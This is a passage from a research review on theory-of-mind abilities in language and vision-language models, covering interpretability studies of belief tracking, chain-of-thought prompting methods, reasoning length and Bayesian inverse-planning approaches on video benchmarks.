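Causal mediation provides the evidence for the last two steps. In one target prompt, the question is about Carla's cup, and the right answer is "coffee", the second drink in the story. In the source prompt, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. Copying the last token's activity from the source prompt to the target prompt at layers after 56 changes the answer to "tea", as expected if that activity contains the drink's name. Copying it at layers 34 to 52 changes the answer to "beer", the first drink in the target story, so the activity in these layers must have encoded "first" rather than "tea".

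Prakash and colleagues found the same steps in Llama-3.1-405B and in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the main model that Sahin and colleagues later used. They ran each experiment on 80 pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly, so the results are little evidence of what happens when a model gets the answer wrong.

Nobody in these stories has a false belief, because each character either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it. When a character has no belief, the model is instructed to answer "unknown". The evidence on false beliefs comes from a smaller check on BigToM, which includes stories like the one about Noor's oat milk. Llama-3-70B seemed to go through similar steps in similar layers, but it stored the information in different directions of its activity. Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

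### When one character can see another

The model needs a further step if the story adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions". Bob now knows that the cup contains coffee, although he did not fill it himself.

According to Prakash and colleagues, when a story says that Bob can see Carla, the model first records this in a visibility ID at that sentence. It keeps one copy of the ID there and passes another to the words of the question. When the two copies match, the model retrieves information about Carla and uses it to answer the question about Bob.

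They tested this by copying activity from a story in which Bob can see Carla to one in which he can't. Copying activity only at the visibility sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and copying it only at the question and answer tokens changed the answer after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither changed the answer alone, but copying both did, as expected if the model matches two copies of the ID there, since replacing only one would leave a mismatch.

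What the model retrieves is less certain, but it seems to be Carla's ordering ID, which would lead to her drink by the same route as before. When the researchers stopped the visibility sentence from drawing on earlier sentences, the effect weakened, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

This step also seems to be harder for models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 72% of the questions correctly when the story did not mention visibility, but only 31% when it did. When the stories had three characters, three objects and three drinks, all three main models still succeeded if visibility was not mentioned, but none did so reliably if it was. A story like Murat's, in which a glimpse through a window changes the answer, depends on this step.

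### How the two accounts fit together

Sahin and colleagues suggest that their signal and the lookback are parts of one process, in which the signal selects the stored or the current value and a lookback then finds the word for it. This also fits the finding by Steele, Wen and Han that models keep the believed and the real colour of a cup in the same part of their activity, since something else must then determine which colour the model uses.

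No experiment has yet tested the two parts together. With only two locations, it is hard to distinguish a pointer from a bias towards one of them. A better test would have at least three locations, or two characters with different beliefs. In the version of the chocolate story where the mother moves the chocolate to the TV stand, Murat's belief and Ayla's belief about Murat's belief are both out of date, but they involve different locations. A signal that only marks beliefs as out of date could not distinguish between the toy box and the drawer, but a mechanism that links each belief to its owner might.

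### Do models have machinery specific to minds?

In people, the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region behind and above the right ear, responds much more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs. Its activity also differs with what someone believes, but not with whether the belief is true. By contrast, the heads in Qwen respond to photographs as well as beliefs and signal mainly whether the content is out of date. Researchers usually interpret the human results as evidence that people have a dedicated system for reasoning about mental states, although some have suggested that working-memory demands could explain part of the difference. Brain imaging measures activity, whereas causal mediation measures effects on the answer, so the two kinds of evidence are not directly comparable.

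Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, applied the neuroscientists' method more directly. They gave models 10 false-belief and 10 false-photograph stories, found the 1% of units whose responses differed most between the two types, and switched them off. This reduced accuracy on three text tests of theory of mind no more than switching off random units did. Switching off units selected by contrasting hard and easy arithmetic problems reduced accuracy more. The researchers included five vision-language models, but tested them only on mathematical and general questions about images. Twenty stories may also be too few to identify the right units.

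*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of stories, with 100 new ones per condition, and reached a different conclusion. It reports causal evidence that groups of units in text models support theory of mind, and suggestive evidence that the same units support pragmatic reasoning, such as working out what a speaker implies. Accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68 across 48 models. Since working out what a speaker implies usually requires inferring what the speaker intends, these units might be specialised for social reasoning in general, which would be compatible with a more general mechanism for detecting outdated information.

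*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also reports apparent evidence for specialised heads, found by a system of AI agents that designs and runs its own experiments on models. One of its prompts states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. In Pythia-1B, a small text model, switching off one head reduced accuracy on what a person believes from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the real facts stayed at 71%. Switching off several other heads reduced accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief to 100%.

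This shows that different heads support the two answers, but not that either group is specific to minds. The prompt states James's belief outright, so the model does not have to infer it from what he saw. The experiment also had no equivalent of the photograph, so the same head might be just as important for reporting the text of an outdated sign.

Sahin and colleagues found no belief-specific mechanism, but they point out that this doesn't rule one out, and they do not claim to have established whether the models reason about minds. They studied only first-order beliefs, with three story templates and two models, and the stories were regular enough that the models might have solved them with an abstract template.

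Their method could easily have missed a belief-specific step, because they copied activity only at the last token of the prompt. By then the model may already have worked out why the information is outdated, which differs between the tasks: Alice was out of sight, the photographer took the picture too early, or the program made a copy. The visibility lookback is a good candidate for such a step, since it starts at an earlier sentence and concerns who can see whom. Prakash and colleagues did not test whether it also works for other cases, such as a security camera that records what Carla does.

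A general mechanism is not necessarily a shortcut, because a model that uses the same attention heads for beliefs and photographs still has to determine what Alice missed. But activity in those heads alone is weak evidence that the model represents Alice as having a mind, since the same activity occurs when the model processes a Python program.

### Tests with images

Multimodal models use something like the answer lookback to find objects in pictures. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed five models three objects in a row or column and asked, for example, for the colour of the square to the left of another. They copied activity at the last token into this run (the target) from a run with different colours and a different direction (the source). In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying from layers 20 to 22 made the model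 look to the position of the source's answer but name the colour there in the target picture. Copying from layer 23 onwards made it name the source's colour. The model had first found which square was meant and then fetched its colour, much as Llama-3-70B found "first" before "beer".

Unlike in text, most of the position information came from the vision encoder, which spread it across the whole picture, including the background. The language model added only a little. Strengthening this signal corrected up to 55% of the errors on natural photographs. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) likewise used causal mediation to show that such models use spatial positions to track which features belong to which object. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) found similar mechanisms and also studied how a model tracks the objects it has already named.

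None of these experiments involves an agent who sees or misses something. Li and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Majumdar and colleagues steered multimodal models on questions about beliefs, but their studies did not test for a general signal of outdated information or for lookbacks. One practical obstacle is that researchers can trace the source of a correct answer only if the model answers correctly often enough. In the grid game, the models were usually wrong about events that happened out of an agent's sight.

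## Does step-by-step reasoning improve answers about other minds?

Writing out reasoning before answering helps models with some questions about other minds and hurts them with others. A plain instruction to think step by step lowered the accuracy of 10 of 12 multimodal models on questions about short films. More specific instructions, such as to list what a character does not know, usually work better, but they can also make a model too quick to assume that a character is ignorant. Most of this evidence comes from text. The results on images and video all come from one study, which compared plain step-by-step prompts with a more structured method called Cognitive Chain-of-Thought.

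### One story, four prompts

In one story from ToMi, a text-based test, Liam, Jackson and Owen enter the front yard, where a radish is in a crate. Liam leaves, and Owen moves the radish to a bottle. The model must then say where Liam will look for the radish.

The simplest prompt contains the story, the question and the two options, and the model answers directly. A plain chain-of-thought prompt adds an instruction to reason step by step. In *Think Twice*, Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) suspected that this makes a model work out what the character knows and answer the question at the same time. Their method, SimToM, draws on simulation theory and uses a separate prompt for each task. In the first, the model lists only the events that the character knows about. In the second, this list replaces the story, and the model answers the question.

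Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, did the opposite. Their prompt, also called PICTURE, keeps the whole story and instructs the model to identify which events the character does and does not know about. The model reasons in free text, and a second prompt extracts the answer.

| Method | Instruction | Result for the radish |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Choose "crate" or "bottle" | One word, with no visible reasoning |
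| Plain chain of thought | Reason step by step, then choose | A typical error is to follow the radish to the bottle |
| SimToM | List the events Liam knows about, then answer from the list alone | GPT-3.5 listed only Liam's arrival and departure, and answered "bottle" |
| PICTURE | Say what Liam does and does not know, then answer | GPT-3.5 wrote that Liam does not know about the move, and answered "crate" |

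SimToM failed here because GPT-3.5 deleted too much from the list. Liam was still in the yard when the radish was in the crate, but the list no longer included that fact, so the model lacked the information needed to determine the answer.

It can also delete a sentence that the answer depends on. In another story, a baker called Amaury takes a jar of raisins. His assistant swaps it for a jar of sultanas, and Amaury does not notice. GPT-3.5 kept the swap but deleted the sentence saying that Amaury did not notice it, then answered that he believed the jar contained sultanas. With PICTURE, GPT-3.5 at first wrote that Amaury was aware of the swap. But it still had the full story, so it found the sentence that contradicted this and answered "raisins".

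Jeon and Lee checked GPT-3.5's reasoning on 50 false-belief questions from ToMi. With SimToM, the model treated something the character had missed as known in 18% of the questions, and something the character knew as unknown in 30%. With PICTURE, the figures were 2% and 6%. When they added a filtering step after PICTURE's reasoning, GPT-3.5's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 58.1% to 34.6% on FANToM, a text test about conversations that people leave and rejoin. Accuracy fell much less on the other two tests (from 86.0% to 81.2% and from 83.6% to 81.9%).

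### False beliefs and true beliefs

Plain chain of thought has a mixed record even in text. In tests by Wilf and colleagues, it reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions from 67% to 34%, whereas SimToM raised it to 81%. When Jeon and Lee repeated the comparison with the same prompts, plain chain of thought lowered accuracy less, from 65% to 55%. Chain of thought raised GPT-4's accuracy from 26% to 74%, and SimToM raised it to 88%. GPT-4's accuracy when answering directly was far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must usually have named the object's real location.

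A method that only makes a model more likely to say "the character doesn't know" would also raise these scores, but it would lower those on true-belief questions. Jeon and Lee report both for GPT-4o:

| Method | ToMi: false belief | ToMi: true belief | FANToM: false belief | FANToM: true belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 80.2% | 64.2% | 52.5% | 89.0% |
| Plain chain of thought | 83.3% | 70.5% | 76.8% | 85.4% |
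| SimToM | 88.1% | 72.2% | 79.6% | 84.5% |
| PICTURE | 90.5% | 91.1% | 91.5% | 79.6% |

On ToMi, PICTURE improved both scores. On FANToM, it raised accuracy on false beliefs by 39 points but lowered accuracy on true beliefs by more than 9. In one FANToM conversation, Elena describes her biggest challenge as a parent while Richard is away receiving a delivery. The right answer is that Richard is unaware of this challenge. A prompt that makes the model search for gaps in Richard's knowledge helps here, but it may also lead the model to answer "unaware" when he heard everything. The gain on false beliefs is much larger than the loss on true beliefs, so this tendency explains only part of the gain.

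For ToMi, the SimToM and PICTURE prompts also give the model hints in the form of three rules, including that a character in a room knows everything that happens there. When Jeon and Lee added these rules to plain chain of thought, GPT-3.5's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 55.3% to 78.8%, not far below the 83.5% it reached with PICTURE. But its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 77.5% to 48.0%, compared with 71.9% under PICTURE. For GPT-3.5, the main advantage of PICTURE over the rules alone was that it did not lead the model to answer as if every character were unaware of what had happened.

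The hints are even stronger for BigToM, another text test. SimToM's prompt states that the story has an unexpected event and that the last sentence may say whether the character noticed it, and PICTURE's prompt also mentions the unexpected event. Part of the large improvement on BigToM could therefore come from information about how its stories work. Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, answered 61.3% of the false-belief questions correctly when answering directly, 74.3% with SimToM and 95.0% with PICTURE. SimToM reduced Gemma 3 12B's accuracy from 75.8% to 67.8%, while PICTURE raised it to 93.1%.

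In a separate experiment, Jeon and Lee inserted a character's name and the words "does not know that" before each event the character had missed. This substantially improved answers about false beliefs without worsening answers about true beliefs. The models could evidently use the information once they had it, so much of the difficulty lies in working out who missed what. Simple rules about rooms are enough to do this in ToMi, but in a film a model has to infer it from doors, distances and gaze. Nobody has yet tested PICTURE on images or video.

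### Perception, situation, norm

Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT), the method of Park and colleagues, divides reasoning into three stages. In the perception stage, the model describes only what it can see in the image, without mentioning emotions or intentions. In the situation stage, it uses this description to explain what is going on between the people. In the norm stage, it considers social conventions and chooses the most plausible answer.

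Park and colleagues tested the method on VAGUE, which has 1,677 pairs of an image and an ambiguous remark. Each remark has four possible interpretations, and only one fits the image. In one example, the speaker asks Person 1 whether they are trying to set a record for not speaking. The image shows Person 1 drinking while Person 3 talks to them. With CoCoT, the reasoning runs as follows:

- Perception: Person 1 is drinking, and Person 3 is speaking to Person 1.
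- Situation: Person 3 wants a conversation, but Person 1 cannot easily reply while drinking.
- Norm: The remark is a joke, and its point is that Person 1 should say something.

They also used 325 questions from MoMentS, the test based on short films. These are the scores of all 12 models, in percent:

| Model | VAGUE: direct | Plain | CoCoT | MoMentS: direct | Plain | CoCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
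| GPT-4o | 61.6 | 60.0 | 67.4 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 72.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9 | 59.5 | 67.3 | 63.8 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 58.3 | 67.6 | 55.0 | 53.0 | 60.0 |
| o1 | 59.8 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 64.2 | 69.2 |
| o3-mini | 38.2 | 40.2 | 43.6 | 56.0 | 52.9 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (high effort) | 59.2 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 62.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 73.1 | 72.3 | 77.4 | 64.8 | 66.8 | 71.3 |
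| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 49.7 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 45.8 | 48.2 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.5 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 49.0 | 37.1 | 41.2 |
| Idefics3-8B | 51.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 40.0 | 35.1 | 37.5 |
| Molmo-7B | 48.0 | 46.0 | 50.0 | 44.0 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 46.0 | 47.4 | 50.2 | 50.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 |

On VAGUE, CoCoT did better than direct answers for every model except Idefics3, and the average gain was 4.4 points. Plain chain of thought made little difference on average.

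The results on MoMentS are much weaker. Plain chain of thought lowered accuracy for every model except Gemini 3.0 Flash and LLaVA-OneVision. CoCoT usually recovered some or all of the loss, but GPT-5.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-VL, Idefics3 and LLaVA-v1.6 still did worse than when they answered directly. Across the 12 models, CoCoT's average advantage over direct answers is only 0.4 points. Park and colleagues report 4.6 points, which does not match these scores.

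Many of the differences are also too small to interpret. GPT-4o's gain of 1.6 points is about five questions out of 325, and GPT-5.2's loss of 0.4 points is about one. Only the gains of the two Gemini models and the 7.8-point loss of Qwen2.5-VL stand out. Some scores, such as 55.00% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, are impossible with 325 questions, so the models may not all have answered the same number of questions.

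GPT-5.2 probably gained nothing from the prompt because its "direct" answers already came after hidden reasoning at a high effort setting. The prompt therefore changed only how it organised that reasoning.

The loss for Qwen2.5-VL is harder to explain. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check the statements in the perception stage against the video frames. Of the statements it could judge, the frames supported 88.1% for both Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o, which improved with CoCoT, so false statements about the scene are unlikely to explain the loss. But the check does not measure omissions. A model could describe the furniture and clothing accurately but omit a glance it needed to answer correctly.

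CoCoT's prompt for VAGUE also contains a hint, since its norm stage tells the model to consider whether the remark is literal, sarcastic or indirect. GPT-4o's results suggest that this hint is not the main reason for the gain. Its score rose from 61.6% to 63.5% with the perception stage alone and to 65.5% with the situation stage added, so two thirds of the improvement came before the norm stage. Describing the picture in more detail is not enough either. An older method, which asks the model for a scene graph (a structured list of objects, their attributes and their relations), lowered all 12 scores on VAGUE by 4 to 13 points.

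Park and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL on examples of three-stage reasoning written by GPT-5.2, which was given the right answers. Without the CoCoT prompt, the trained model scored 43.1% on VAGUE, compared with 38.5% before training. The size of this gain is uncertain because the trained model answered only 253 questions, while the earlier score appears to come from all 1,677.

### Can a model reason for too long?

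Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared five reasoning models with four other models on three text tests. Hi-ToM has beliefs nested up to four deep, ToMATO uses conversations between characters, and ToMBench covers many kinds of mental state. In each row, the second model is the one that reasons:

| Pair | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
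| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7%, 74.7% | 82.2%, 81.7% | 79.7%, 81.8% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 60.7%, 54.7% | 82.2%, 79.2% | 79.7%, 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4%, 54.9% | 78.2%, 74.9% | 76.3%, 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without and with reasoning | 55.8%, 48.1% | 70.5%, 64.8% | 67.4%, 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B without and with reasoning | 58.6%, 68.0% | 73.2%, 71.4% | 75.4%, 77.5% |

The reasoning models always did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO. The Qwen3 rows are the fairest comparison, because the same model can run with or without reasoning. Even there, reasoning lowered the smaller model's score on Hi-ToM and raised the larger model's.

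OpenAI lets users set how much effort o3 puts into reasoning. On Hi-ToM, o3's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the lowest setting to 69.3% at the highest, but the setting made almost no difference on the other two tests. DeepSeek-R1's errors on Hi-ToM were concentrated in very long responses, most of them between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues conclude that prolonged reasoning is harmful on complex questions about other minds.

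They also found that some reasoning is better than none. A plain chain-of-thought prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on Hi-ToM from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B's from 52.5% to 64.7%. Both baselines are lower than the models' scores in the main comparison (69.4% and 58.6%), so the real gains may be about half as large.

Qwen3-32B often succeeded on different questions with reasoning than without it. Of 240 fourth-order questions, it answered 58 correctly in both modes, 49 only with reasoning and 39 only without. Always choosing the better mode would have raised its accuracy to 61%, from 45% with reasoning and 40% without. Gong and colleagues tried a simple way to adapt the amount of reasoning. They stopped a model when it was about to write "wait" for the third time and made it answer. On Hi-ToM, this raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Qwen from 57.1% to 70.1%, but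 Qwen3-32B gained only 0.2 percentage points.

### Were the long answers cut off?

The output limit may be a simpler explanation for the long errors. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens for every model where they could adjust the setting. At roughly four to five characters per token in English, that is about 8,000 to 10,000 characters, the range where DeepSeek-R1's errors peak. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning never gives an answer, and the question counts as wrong.

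Such a cutoff would explain several of the findings. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so more answers to them would be cut off. A cutoff would make many responses almost equally long, which would explain a narrow peak better than a gradual breakdown in reasoning would. It would also explain why models improve when forced to answer. Gong and colleagues ended the reasoning at a chosen length by inserting the marker that closes it, so that the model had to answer. With a cap of 1,500 tokens, Qwen3-8B rose from 48.1% to 70.6% on Hi-ToM. Qwen3-32B did best with a cap of 2,000 tokens, 48 below the general limit. If that limit applied to its normal runs, the capped model reasoned for almost as long, so its advantage must have come mainly from always giving an answer.

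The limit cannot explain every error. When Gong and colleagues read the reasoning behind wrong answers, they found real mistakes, such as a conclusion that Owen knew about a move that happened after he had left. On ToMATO, the errors were less concentrated in long responses, but the reasoning models still did worse. The interpretation of o3's results depends on whether the limit included its hidden reasoning. If it did, higher effort would have left less room for the answer; otherwise, o3 is the best evidence that too much reasoning does harm. Counting unfinished answers or repeating the experiment with a much higher limit would help settle this.

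Hi-ToM is also a poor test for this purpose because it has a known shortcut, a simple rule that gets 95% of the questions right. A model that answers quickly might be using something like this rule, while one that reasons through every belief has more chances to make a mistake. Reasoning about nested beliefs should get harder with each level, but applying the rule does not. DeepSeek-V3's scores look suspicious because they hardly change with depth, going from 65% on first-order questions to 61% on fourth-order ones, whereas DeepSeek-R1's fall from 76% to 20%.

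### Taking away the answer options

Gong and colleagues also removed the answer options from Hi-ToM, which typically has about 15 per question. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B with reasoning from 48.1% to 62.9%, while Qwen3-8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. With the options present, the reasoning models often went through the list looking for a reason to choose each one, a shortcut that Gong and colleagues call option matching. Without the options, they followed the events of the story in order.

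The output limit could be part of the reason here too, since a model that discusses 15 containers writes more and is more likely to be cut off. But the reasoning also changed, so option matching probably causes some of the harm.

Next, they hid the options while the model was reasoning and showed them before it answered. This helped on Hi-ToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench, whose questions are more open-ended. In a ToMBench story, Xiao Hong and Xiao Fang are watching other children play, and Xiao Hong smiles at Xiao Fang. Without the options, the model interpreted the smile as a suggestion to go to the park. The options included a suggestion to make new friends together, which had not come up in its reasoning. In such cases, the model needs the options to work out what kind of explanation is expected. A smile can have many explanations, so hiding the options is risky for most questions about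 intentions in pictures and video.

### Stories with one altered detail

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning models. They wrote new stories that models could not have memorised, based on the small changes that GPT-3.5 had failed on in 2023, such as transparent containers. The results cover seven stories with two questions each. Claude, the only model they could run both with and without reasoning, scored 71% with reasoning and 50% without.

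One of the stories shows how reasoning can help. Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, claiming that the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer to toys, because Jake had just put them there and had written the label himself. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the model already had the ability and that reasoning made it more likely to find the right answer.

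Answers that were close, or that the model corrected when asked, got half marks. Claude without reasoning got half marks on six of the 14 questions, which account for its whole disadvantage. The difference is therefore between answers that were right immediately and answers that were close or needed a second attempt. A test of 14 questions is also weak evidence for a general claim about robustness.

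Almost every model failed two of the stories, with or without step-by-step reasoning. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Adu should see the flower on the suitcase when he comes back into the room, but Claude reasoned that this was a "classic false belief task" and answered "chest". Its step-by-step reasoning supported the familiar answer. De Haan and colleagues suggest that one has to picture the scene to notice how it differs from the classic task. The story also says that Adu does not know what happened while he was away, which encourages the same mistake. People also fail on some changes of this kind.

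The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Gong and colleagues used long chains of moves and nested beliefs, while de Haan and colleagues used short stories in which one detail overturns the obvious answer. A model has little chance to lose track or run out of tokens in a short story, and rechecking the detail is often enough to get the answer right.

De Haan and colleagues also reprint results that Hyunwoo Kim and others published in 2025 on a reworded version of ToMi. As o3-mini's effort setting rose from low to high, its accuracy on false beliefs went from 62.5% to 99.5%, but its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 65.5% to 28.5%, so its average stayed at 64%. More reasoning seems mainly to have made o3-mini assume that characters were mistaken. The larger model o1, by contrast, improved on true beliefs from 37% to 49% and stayed above 95% on false beliefs.

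### Where reasoning helps

Written reasoning can make a model use a visible cue that it would otherwise neglect, but it cannot supply a cue that the model missed. Park and colleagues used an object detector to check the things GPT-4o named in its descriptions, and it found 81% of them in the images of VAGUE but only 73% in the frames of MoMentS. The perception stage alone improved GPT-4o's answers on VAGUE but reduced its score on MoMentS from 70.7% to 68.5%. Adding the situation stage reduced it further, to 66.4%, and the score exceeded that of direct answers only when all three stages were used. CoCoT was no better than plain chain of thought on questions about what a character perceives or knows, where missing a cue such as a glance or a closed door matters most.

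Reasoning helps with nested beliefs if it covers every person in the question. OpenToM gives better evidence of this than Hi-ToM, because an audit found no shortcut in OpenToM. On its simpler second-order questions about locations, GPT-3.5 scored 32 out of 100 with direct answers, 44 with plain chain of thought, 46 with SimToM and 62 with PICTURE. But PICTURE covers only one character's knowledge. In a ToMi story, Lucas leaves the crawlspace and Logan then moves the broccoli from a drawer to a bucket. When asked where Logan thinks Lucas will look, GPT-3.5 correctly listed what Logan knew but answered "bucket", without considering that Lucas had missed the move. SimToM has the same weakness. On FANToM's second-order questions, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 69%, while plain chain of thought raised it to 87%.

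The benefit of step-by-step reasoning for interpreting ambiguous social meaning depends on how the model structures its steps. In MoMentS, accuracy on non-literal communication, such as sarcasm, was 56.3% with direct answers, 46.7% with plain chain of thought and 59.3% with CoCoT. The 325 questions cover seven categories, so CoCoT's 3-point gain over direct answers may amount to only one or two questions, but the 9.6-point drop with plain chain of thought is larger. VAGUE is stronger evidence that structured reasoning helps, because it is a bigger test and nearly all the models improved.

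One of the text stories that de Haan and colleagues used shows how unstructured reasoning can go wrong. A boy is cleaning the kitchen for his father when a bag of flour falls out of a cabinet and bursts. His father comes in and says that everything is so clean now. Claude recognised the sarcasm when it answered without reasoning. When it reasoned first, it considered sarcasm but decided that the father had looked only at the clean part of the room. The story doesn't specify where he was looking, so longer reasoning gave the model more opportunity to invent an innocent explanation. An image of the kitchen could rule out that explanation if the model noticed where the father was looking.

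## Does it help to infer mental states with an explicit probabilistic model?

Probabilistic methods have made 2024 language models much more accurate on two tests that use household videos. On one test, GPT-4o scored 44% when it answered directly and 95% as part of such a method. These methods have a smaller and less certain advantage over newer models. Both tests also use simulated characters who pursue clear goals, which suits methods that assume people act rationally.

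A model that reasons in free text can settle on one explanation of a person's actions without comparing it with others. A probabilistic method scores each candidate explanation by how well it accounts for those actions.

### From actions back to goals

Planning goes from mental states to actions. Someone who wants juice and thinks it is in the fridge will probably open the fridge. Inverse planning works backwards, inferring an agent's goals and beliefs by finding which ones would make its observed actions most likely. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed it in 2009 as an account of how people understand one another's actions. It is Bayesian because it uses Bayes' rule, under which the probability of an explanation is proportional to how plausible it was beforehand multiplied by how likely it makes the observations.

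For a person with goal $g$ and belief $b_t$ at step $t$, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *MMToM-QA*, write the rule essentially as

$$P(g, b_t \mid s_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) \propto P(g)\,P(b_0) \prod_{\tau=1}^{t} \pi(a_\tau \mid g, b_\tau)\, P(b_\tau \mid b_{\tau-1}, s_\tau).$$

$s$ stands for the states of the world and $a$ for the person's actions. $\pi(a_\tau \mid g, b_\tau)$ is the probability that someone with goal $g$ and belief $b_\tau$ would take action $a_\tau$. The last term describes how the belief changes with what the person can see. $P(g)$ and $P(b_0)$ are the probabilities of the goal and the initial belief before the person acts.

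To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a woman walks into the kitchen, passes the fridge and opens a cabinet. She wants either juice or crisps, and we don't know whether she believes the item is in the fridge or the cabinet. If she believes it is in the cabinet, the chance that she passes the fridge is 0.9 and the chance that she then opens the cabinet is 0.8, so the chance that she does both is 0.72. If she believes it is in the fridge, the chances are 0.1 and 0.2, so the chance that she does both is 0.02.

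| She wants | She believes it is in the | Probability beforehand | Probability of her actions | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice | Fridge | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 2% |
| Juice | Cabinet | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.072 | 18% |
| Crisps | Fridge | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Crisps | Cabinet | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.324 | 80% |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.405. She probably wants crisps. But if someone tells us that she wants juice, only the first two rows matter, and the probability that she believes it is in the cabinet is 0.072/0.080, or 90%. The method can infer this belief even if the juice is really in the fridge, because it predicts what she would do from her belief rather than from the facts.

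Now suppose the cabinet contains crisps but no juice, and she closes it without taking anything. If the chance that she does this is 0.05 when she wants crisps and 0.95 when she wants juice, the probability that she wants juice rises from 20% to 82%. She has also learned that the juice is not in the cabinet, so the model has to update her belief before interpreting her next action.

### Searching a simulated apartment

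MMToM-QA, the test by Jin and colleagues, has 600 questions about 134 videos of a person looking for things in a simulated apartment. Each question comes with a video clip and a text that describes the rooms and the person's actions. Half of the questions are about the person's beliefs and half are about their goals. Each question has two answer options, one clearly more likely than the other.

In one clip, Emily walks past a wine glass on a table without picking it up. Only the video shows this. According to the text, there are no cupcakes in the cabinets but there is one in the microwave. At the end she may be heading for the microwave, so she is more likely to want the cupcake than the wine glass.

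The method introduced with the test, BIP-ALM, works in four steps:

1. A vision system turns each frame into a list of objects and their spatial relations. GPT-4 turns the text into statements such as "In(apple, fridge)" and actions such as "walk towards kitchen".
2. The method merges the two into one sequence of states and actions. It uses the text to fill in the initial state and the video to update it.
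3. GPT-4 turns the two answer options into two hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a belief.
4. A smaller language model estimates how likely each action is under each hypothesis. The method multiplies these probabilities, as in the kitchen example, and chooses the hypothesis with the larger product.

The smaller model, LLaMA 2 or GPT-J, replaces the hand-written planner that earlier versions of inverse planning needed. Jin and colleagues trained it on 1,000 other simulated videos with known goals and beliefs. These are some of the results with video and text:

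| Question | People | GPT-4V | BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, when the object is in the container the person is about to open | 95.8% | 94.0% | 88.0% |
| Belief, when the object is not there | 96.7% | 13.0% | 68.0% |
| Goal, after the person closes a container without taking anything | 83.3% | 4.0% | 72.0% |
| All seven types of question | 93.0% | 44.0% | 76.7% |

GPT-4V seems to have based many of its answers to belief questions on the object's real location. It scored 4% on the third type, which suggests that it usually chose something in the container as the person's goal, even though the person had just left it there.

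BIP-ALM's advantage probably does not come mainly from its training data. Training another model, Video-LLaMA 2, on the same videos did not raise its overall score above chance. Even without the extra training, BIP-ALM with small language models beat GPT-4. BIP-ALM also did reasonably well on 40 additional videos in which three people controlled the character in apartments new to the method.

BIP-ALM relied more on text than on video. With LLaMA 2, it scored 70.5% with text alone, 61.2% with video alone and 76.7% with both. People gained more from adding video to text, going from 82.5% to 93.0%. BIP-ALM's symbols also omit the direction someone is walking, so the model can't work out which containers lie ahead.

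### Helping and hindering

BIP-ALM models one person at a time. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to pairs of people who help each other, hinder each other or act independently. Its test has 900 three-option questions on 225 simulated interactions. The text and the video show different parts of what happened, so a model has to combine them.

In one interaction, Kevin is looking for a magazine, and Jessica tells him to try the cabinet in the bedroom. He looks there and doesn't find one. She may have tried to help and been mistaken, or she may have misled him on purpose. The question therefore specifies that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet, so the best explanation is that she misled him on purpose. Every question specifies two of three things about a person (what they believe about the world, whether they want to help, and what they think the other person wants)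 and requires inferring the third.

The accompanying method, LIMP, combines all three into one hypothesis $H$ about person $i$ and scores what the person says as well as what they do:

$$P(H \mid \text{events}) \propto P(H) \prod_{t} \pi(a_i^t \mid \text{past}, H)\; \pi(u_i^t \mid \text{past}, H),$$

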